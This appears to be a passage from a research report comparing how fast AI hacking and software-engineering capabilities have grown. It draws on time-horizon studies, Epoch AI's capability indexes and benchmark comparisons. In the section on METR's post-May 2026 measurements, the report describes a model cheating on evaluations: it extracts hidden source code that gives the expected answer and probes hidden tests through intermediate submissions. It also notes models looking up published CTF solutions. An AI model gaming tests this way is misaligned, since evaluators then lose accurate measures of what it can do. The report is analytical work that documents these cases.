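Xiaomi reports coding results only for the copy of the model trained on coding, and security results only for the copy trained on security. It could have tested directly whether coding training affects the security score by running the coding-trained copy on the security benchmark and comparing the result with the 31.3% from before that training. Xiaomi released the starting model, the training tasks and the software, so outside researchers could run this test themselves.

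One result from the same experiment suggests that some skills do carry over. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose from 37.1% to 52.8%, apparently in the copy trained on office-style knowledge work. If learning to search documents and use business software improves command-line work this much, training on code could well improve the parts of a CTF task that consist of running commands and reading their output. It might help less with the parts that require knowing how attacks work.

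Training directly on hacking tasks can improve a model with little data. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let a 32-billion-parameter coding model attempt 54 easy CTF tasks, then trained it to imitate its own 33 successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. After five passes through this data, the model did better than the original on 36 new tasks, however many attempts the two were allowed.

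After ten passes, the model did better on single attempts at the practice tasks, but its attempts had become less varied, so extra attempts helped it less. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@12, which affects comparisons that report hacking at pass@12 and coding at pass@1. The study's headline improvement of more than 40% for under $36 of computing comes from changes such as rewriting the prompt after each failure, not from this training.

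Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, trained a 35-billion-parameter planner that writes a short strategy for reproducing a flaw. A second model, which they did not train, carries out the strategy. The planner learned from 260 CyberGym tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives results on 200 other tasks, with up to eight attempts at each. In the first column, the second model had no planner but received notes on its earlier failures.

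| Model carrying out the plan | Notes only | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

Training improved the planner by 12 to 15 points, or an average of 0.63 in log-odds. The untrained planner is a weak baseline, however, since it did worse than simple notes. The trained planner beat the notes by 4 to 7.5 points. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement over the untrained planner to reinforcement learning, but the trained planner had also gone through the imitation stage, so the effects of the two can't be separated. They did not run a general coding benchmark.

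### From small models to frontier models

*Mastermind* gives one reason to think that lessons from small models can apply to large ones. Its planner trained only on attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, yet it helped the stronger GPT-5.5 about as much as it helped GPT-5.4 mini. Knowing what to try next seems useful whichever model carries out the plan.

The source of the training examples is a more serious obstacle. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from R1-0528, Cisco's from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Xiaomi's 9B model from MiMo. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so reinforcement learning probably has to produce more of the improvement. The small contribution of reinforcement learning in these studies may therefore be partly due to good teacher models.

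Results from small models may also understate how much training can improve difficult hacking. A 9-billion-parameter model would rarely complete a full exploit, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to reinforce. Scores from Xiaomi's larger models suggest that size matters more for exploitation than for coding. Flash was within four points of Pro on all three coding tests and slightly ahead on CyberGym, but Pro's score was almost twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym.

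R1 doesn't have this problem, because V3-Base was close to the frontier in size when DeepSeek trained it. R1 remains the best available example of how reasoning training affects coding scores. The comparison still lacks a Cybench score for the original V3, in a scaffold that doesn't penalise R1 for its weak tool use.

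## Independent time-horizon studies of hacking and software tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that since late 2024, the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled about every 4.7 months, and the length of software tasks about every 4.2 months. These rates are too close to tell apart. In mid-2025, models could complete much longer software tasks than hacking tasks, but much of that gap probably came from how researchers timed the human experts. It is hard to tell from these data whether reasoning training changed the pace, because they include few models from before late 2024.

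### Three series for hacking and one for software

In July 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer working at his own expense, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). He tested nine models on tasks from five benchmarks, with one attempt per task. Two of the benchmarks consist of short command-line exercises, such as completing a half-written command, and the other three, including Cybench, consist of CTF challenges. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon doubled about every five months on the trend through the seven leading models.

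Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of roughly three hours.

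The third series is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task; Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months.

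For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, using the same 80% success rate and only models from o1-preview onward. The table converts each doubling time $d$, in months, into an 18-month growth factor of $2^{18/d}$.

| Series | Skill | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | hacking | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 12-fold |
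| Lyptus | hacking | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 3.6-fold |
| Lyptus | hacking | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 9-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 months | 5-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14-fold |
| METR, original estimate | software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 6-fold |
| METR, recalculated by AISI | software | 80% | from o1-preview | 4.2 months | 20-fold |

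### 14-fold or 20-fold

The fairest comparison is between AISI's February estimate and its recalculation of METR's series, since both start in late 2024 and use the same success rate. At the estimated rates, a 10-minute hacking horizon would grow to about 2 hours 20 minutes in 18 months, and a 10-minute software horizon to about 3 hours 15 minutes.

That difference is well within the uncertainty. When AISI left out one model at a time, its hacking estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or 21-fold to 12-fold growth, which includes the 20-fold growth in software. The true uncertainty is larger, because leaving out single models doesn't test for errors in the human times or for an unlucky choice of tasks. AISI's estimate also moved by 3.3 months between November and February, far more than the half-month gap between hacking and software.

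The rates give a rough estimate of $D$, the security gain minus the coding gain in log-odds. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, each doubling adds about 0.6 in log-odds on a task of fixed length. Over 18 months, hacking would gain 2.3 and software 2.6, so $D$ would be about −0.3. This assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate in both sets of tasks, which may be wrong.

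Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's software time horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If the 2025 rate lasted all year, the average doubling time over the two years was 5.1 months, close to the 5.7 months Lyptus found for hacking since 2024.

Two features of the measurements could hide a real difference between the growth rates for hacking and software. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, which makes the two rates look more alike. Token limits may matter more. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, while AISI holds its limit at 2.5 million. AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so its fixed limit probably slows the measured growth in hacking. With enough tokens in both studies, hacking might have kept pace with software or grown faster.

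### Minutes for hacking, over an hour for software

Peters's six-minute figure was about a tenth of the software horizon at the time, which he took to be about an hour. METR's figure for o3 was higher, at 1 hour 32 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

Differences in the human times explain a good part of this. Peters used Cybench's first-solve times, which make tasks look short because they come from teams of some of the fastest competitors in the world. METR says the times of its contractors, who start with little context, probably overstate how long an expert needs.

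The bias also affected the other two CTF collections. Peters had no competition records for them, so he estimated their times with help from an AI model, using Cybench tasks as reference points. When a reader raised the problem of the fastest competitors' times, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

If an ordinary expert takes five times as long as the winning team, a six-minute horizon becomes 30 minutes. Applying this correction to every task would leave the doubling time unchanged, because it would multiply every model's horizon by five. But Peters used elite teams' times only for the CTFs, not for the short command-line exercises. His method may therefore have shortened the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, which would make growth look slower than it was.

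Peters also allowed at most 25 tool calls per challenge, and 15 on the easiest collection. In the joint government test of o1, models had 100 messages for each Cybench task. Peters's limit may have left models too few turns to solve some of the long challenges.

Hacking may also be harder for models than programming. Peters suggests that attacks involve long exploration with little useful feedback, and that a single wrong step can ruin them, whereas a programmer gets more chances to debug. He can't tell from his data how much this matters compared with the timing.

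Later measurements of the two skills are closer together. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% software horizon of 25 minutes. Sonnet 4.5, released the next month, had an 80% hacking horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks, even with the token limit. The two horizons differ by less than a factor of two, although they come from different models.

The gap between software and hacking horizons was wider for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the model's 50% software horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lyptus's estimate for hacking was 3.2 hours, according to *Import AI 452*. Lyptus's two-million-token budget probably accounts for some of the gap.

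Estimates of the time horizons themselves are much less reliable than estimates of how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

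If METR's stronger contractors tended to take on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could affect the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

### Did the trend bend when reasoning models arrived?

Peters's series includes too few reasoning models to show whether reasoning training changed the slope of the trend. Only two of its seven models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models. The other five came before reasoning training: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on every CTF without running them, because they can only continue a text. The series also omits GPT-4, which leaves a gap from March 2022 to June 2024.

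Different estimates for the earliest models also explain why Peters and Lyptus disagree so much about the long-run rate. A five-month doubling time that reaches six minutes in June 2025 implies that the version of GPT-2 released in November 2019 had a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than Peters's shortest task. Lyptus put GPT-2 at 30 seconds. Starting from a horizon a thousand times longer makes the estimated growth much slower, so neither long-run figure is a good baseline for judging progress after 2024.

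Lyptus's two rates suggest that growth in the hacking horizon accelerated. They imply that the horizon took roughly a year or more to double before 2024. But the faster period begins at least eight months before o1-preview was released, and it ends with two models that lie above both trend lines. Those two models may account for much of the apparent change.

AISI's estimates are weak evidence that any acceleration in hacking came late. In November 2025, more than a year after o1-preview, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, no faster than METR's original estimate for software. Three months later, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI doesn't say which period the earlier estimate covers, so a different starting date may explain part of the change.

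A late acceleration would fit the jump in Claude's Cybench scores in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's scores rose steeply at the same time. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, notes that GPT-5 solved 40% of the web-exploitation test CVE-Bench in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% in November. On OpenAI's internal CTFs, the score rose from 27% to 76%.

The software series sped up more gradually. Its long-run doubling time was about 210 days, which then fell to 185 and later to 135 days. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, despite a great increase in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI has used formal statistics to test for a break in the trend.

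The software series has few early models as well. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current version of the series. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they needed large changes to the scaffold, and others because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier. In the original series, METR had also slightly modified its scaffold for o1-preview and o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so the first reasoning models ran under slightly different conditions from the models before them.

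The scale is another worry, because METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes. The software horizon passed through that range as it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Reasoning models arrived in the middle of that period, so the scale alone could have produced a bend in the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to have tracked overall ability on its tasks quite well, even where the stated number of minutes was wrong. Nobody has published the same check for the hacking series.

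### Larger token budgets

Lyptus also raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, and the model's 50% hacking horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress.

Some of the increase was probably luck. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. The rerun gave the model a second chance as well as a larger budget, while its lucky successes from the first run still counted.

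METR's results for GPT-5 give an idea of how much a second try helps. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5.3 Codex behaves similarly on hacking tasks, a second try with the same budget would raise its success rate near the horizon from 50% to about 58%, and its horizon from 3.1 to about 4.6 hours. The larger budget would then account for the remaining rise to 10.5 hours, which is still more than a doubling.

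Token budgets therefore affect the comparison of horizon lengths more than any other choice in these studies. The 10.5-hour hacking horizon is close to METR's 12-hour software horizon for Opus 4.6, although the models differ. Budgets could also change the growth rate if newer models make better use of extra tokens, as AISI found in its wider study of token budgets. AISI says that without a token limit, success rates on its hacking tasks are now too high to calculate a horizon.

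### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after AISI's February estimate, and both performed well above its trend. AISI says it is unclear whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the jump is very uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Estimating an 80% time horizon requires tasks long enough that the model starts to fail, and AISI had almost none.

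Six tasks are also too few to show that the horizon is beyond eight hours. A model that reliably solves 80% of all tasks of this length and none of the rest would still solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time. AISI adds that it has few human timings for these tasks, so their stated lengths may be wrong.

Results on AISI's simulated networks provide separate evidence of a jump. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a small, undefended company network and attempts a 32-step attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These runs allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in the horizon series.

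Software results departed less from their trend than hacking results did. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This could mean the jump was larger in hacking, but METR tested an early version of the model, and METR's tasks were too short to measure it well. As of May 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, so that model's hacking result cannot be compared with a software result.

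### METR's measurements after May 2026

METR (2026) next tried to extend the series with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it began testing before the model's release in June. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so it couldn't add a firm new point to the trend.

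Hacking tests have a similar problem. Peters found that models searched the web for published CTF solutions until he restricted their network access. An automatic checker can't distinguish a flag found that way from one obtained by breaking in.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

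A program can check nearly every task in all four series, so reinforcement learning can reward both hacking and software skills. Similar growth in the two is therefore less surprising than it would be for unrelated skills. It also doesn't show that models are improving as fast at the parts of an attack that are hard to score, such as choosing a worthwhile target or deciding when to stop.

### What AISI thinks drives the gains

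AISI measures its trend from the emergence of reasoning models in late 2024, but it doesn't attribute the growth to reasoning training. It describes software engineering as a broader skill related to hacking, and presents METR's similar doubling time as further evidence of growing autonomy in both. This fits the view, reported by The Decoder, that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of such progress.

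AISI says that more tokens and stronger scaffolds would both improve on its published results. It also found that the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested earlier, and concludes that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release.

Peters likewise thinks that hacking and software horizons have the same industry-wide causes, including larger models, better algorithms and more computing per answer. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the faster growth in software horizons since 2024 to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can't keep expanding so quickly.

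A common cause driving both skills would produce similar doubling times, but they would also appear if developers had trained models on coding and security separately and made comparable progress in each. OpenAI and Google were both selling models with dedicated security training by 2026, so the horizon series alone can't rule out separate training as the explanation for the most recent gains.

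## Epoch AI's tests for a break in the trend

Epoch AI found that progress on general, software and mathematics measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but it did not run the same test on a measure of hacking. Its separate hacking index puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of a trend that starts in early 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared. The method behind Epoch's hacking and software indexes hides any lasting difference in growth between the two fields, so the indexes can't show whether reasoning training helped hacking or software more.

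### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, much as an IQ test combines different kinds of question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the formula, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. In log-odds, it is:

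$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

- $p$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that one would expect model $m$ to get on benchmark $b$.
- $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get more capable.

Each extra point of capability adds $\alpha_b$, the benchmark's slope, to a model's log-odds on that benchmark, so its expected score rises along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Because slopes differ, the same improvement can change scores by very different amounts on two equally difficult benchmarks. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from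 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

This makes $D$, the security gain minus the coding gain in log-odds, harder to interpret. If the tasks in a hacking benchmark are about equally hard, the benchmark tends to have a steep slope, and its log-odds will rise quickly even if models are improving at the same pace in hacking and coding. Some of the variation in $D$ between benchmarks may therefore come from their slopes.

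Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or information about training. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* offers some support for this, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But models released years apart will differ on almost any test, which raises both figures.

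### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and five accelerated smoothly. The eighth, the "reasoning split", used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

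A more flexible curve always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on later models, then added another observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the following six months.

Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. On those three, reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a sudden break.

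Epoch AI updated the ECI result with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

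WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The lack of tools alone does not convincingly explain the result, since Sun and colleagues found that thinking helped most on competition mathematics, where models also had no tools. Epoch adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

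None of the four measures is specific to hacking, although METR's suite includes some security tasks. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have deliberately worked to improve performance. A program can also check a CTF flag, so progress in hacking might have sped up as well, but the study did not test this.

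### A break before o1-preview

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI complicates the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the highest ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, entirely before that release. When applied to METR's time horizons, the same method put the bend in October 2024.

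Critics object that a model can't have caused a change that started before its release. Epoch said only that the bend "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The April 2026 study addresses the objection better because it separates reasoning models from other models, which doesn't require a single date at which all models speed up. Its method also allows for a jump, which the earlier method did not.

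That difference affects the estimated date a lot. If capability jumps and then grows faster, two connected lines can reach the higher level only if the steeper one starts too early. The reasoning line in Epoch's September update, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. So a bend in April 2024 is compatible with a jump in September 2024.

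The scores of the non-reasoning models give the critics a stronger argument. These are some of the models that set a new non-reasoning record:

| Non-reasoning model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated version | September 2024 | 132.7 |
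| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the eleven months after GPT-4, then by 11.1 in the next twelve. The second rate is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the 6 that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models over the whole period. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore seems to have sped up too, which suggests that long chains of thought were not the only cause of the acceleration. But only 3.5 of the 11.1 points came before o1-preview, so the scores don't suggest that the acceleration began before reasoning models appeared.

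The early scores are imprecise, however. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat first year may be partly measurement error. If the change was real, developers may also have been using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to train models without long chains of thought. Epoch says the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean.

### Could the measures share a flaw?

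Another objection is that the acceleration comes from a change in the tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that new benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis calculates that the new benchmarks' average slope is about 1.5 times that of older ones. As they were added to the index, its measure of "general capability" may have become closer to a measure of reasoning ability.

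Lewis thinks METR's time horizons could have the same flaw, so they may not be independent confirmation. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that probably separate models more sharply. If so, steady improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, which happened at about the same time as the apparent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which raises a similar concern.

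This would also explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration, since it is a single benchmark with no join between older and newer tests.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes and still measure capability correctly, because the ECI formula allows for different slopes. Epoch AI maintains that a change in the ECI's slope means faster or slower progress, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts. Epoch's September update extended the trend without answering the objection. A useful test would be to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model and see whether the acceleration remains.

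### The hacking index

Epoch also calculates indexes for particular fields. Its software and mathematics indexes use benchmarks already in the ECI. The ECI contains almost no security tests, so Epoch added 34 for its hacking index, the Cyber ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

The evidence is narrower than the count of 34 benchmarks suggests, because 15 of them appear to be OpenAI's internal cyber ranges, each counted separately. The others include Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's CTF challenges. Nearly all of them measure attack skills.

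The index has one clear advantage over raw scores, which is that it can allow for differences in how the tests count attempts. Some report single attempts and others count any success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts, but the fit gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. Epoch also lowers the maximum score where some tasks seem impossible, to 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym.

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared recent models with a straight-line trend fitted to hacking scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both were probably ahead of the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

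Much of the Mythos jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 real cryptocurrency contracts that attackers had exploited. Scores on these tests could still rise when those on Cybench and CyberGym were already close to the maximum. But several of the tests are new, so few older models have scores on them. Lewis's concern about new benchmarks therefore applies to the hacking index too.

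The result is mainly about exploiting known flaws. Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had reported. In May 2026 the number was 262% above its 2025 baseline. That could reflect a better model, but the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free model usage from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw.

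There is no agreement on whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its hacking trends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, maintains in *The AI Security Landscape* that current hacking abilities follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. *How good is Mythos?* also put Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead on hacking.

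On the ECI, which measures general ability, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, about one month behind the trend for reasoning models. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, about one month ahead. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have been further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general ability, but only by a few months, and the two trends were fitted differently.

Epoch's September data has no ECI score for Mythos Preview. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later and scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in April, it was about two and a half months ahead of the general trend. Its estimated lead in hacking is larger, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the two leads could be equal.

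### Why the indexes can't compare growth

Epoch AI warns against plotting the hacking and software indexes together to see which rose faster after o1, because its method scales every field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the ECI.

Suppose, for example, that each 10-point rise in the ECI adds 1.0 to models' log-odds on coding tests and 2.0 on hacking tests. $D$ is then +1.0, a large advantage for hacking. But the fit gives the coding tests a slope of 0.1 and the hacking tests a slope of 0.2. To calculate a field's index, Epoch keeps these slopes fixed and converts scores back into points. Coding gains 1.0/0.1 = 10 points and hacking gains 2.0/0.2 = 10 points, so the difference disappears.

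A sudden change in one field can still show up in that field's index. If the next model's ECI also rises by 10 points but its log-odds on hacking tests rise by 3.0, its hacking index will rise by 15. The indexes can also show that one company's models are unusually good in a field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the ECI.

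A one-off jump with the first reasoning models should therefore be visible if enough models from before and after it took the same security tests. The hacking data is thin for this period. OpenAI's CTF results, for example, count as two benchmarks, one for o3 and earlier models and another for GPT-5 and later ones. Epoch publishes the scores behind the hacking index in a data file, but its article and documentation give no hacking index for o1 or o3.

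### A rough placement of o1 and o3

Scores on individual tests allow a rough comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. o1's ECI is 142.7, 13.9 points above GPT-4o's. In the joint government test, o1 gained 0.68 in log-odds over GPT-4o on Cybench. In OpenAI's own tests, it gained about 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. $D$ is therefore −0.04, with a margin of roughly ±0.5, so there is no sign that o1 gained more in hacking than in repository coding.

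Both gains are small given that o1 leads GPT-4o by 13.9 points on ECI. Even on WeirdML, where scores rise slowly with ECI, a lead of that size would correspond to a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. o1's high ECI probably comes more from mathematics and other reasoning tests than from hacking or repository work.

GPT-4.5 can again serve as the non-reasoning control for o3. A line through o3-mini and o3 gives the expected score for a reasoning model with GPT-4.5's ECI of 137.6. If GPT-4.5's actual score is lower, reasoning models have an advantage on that test beyond what their general capability predicts.

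| Test | Expected score at GPT-4.5's ECI | GPT-4.5's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional CTFs | 8% | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, using 49.3% for o3-mini | 35% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, using 61% for o3-mini | 55% | 38% |

GPT-4.5 did worse than expected on the CTFs, but only by two or three challenges out of 35 to 50. On SWE-bench Verified, it did about as well as expected using one of the two scores for o3-mini, and much worse using the other, 61%. If the 61% score is right, reasoning models had an extra advantage in repository coding as well as in hacking. A line through two models is also a weak basis for prediction, so this comparison can't establish that o3 stood higher in one field than in the other.
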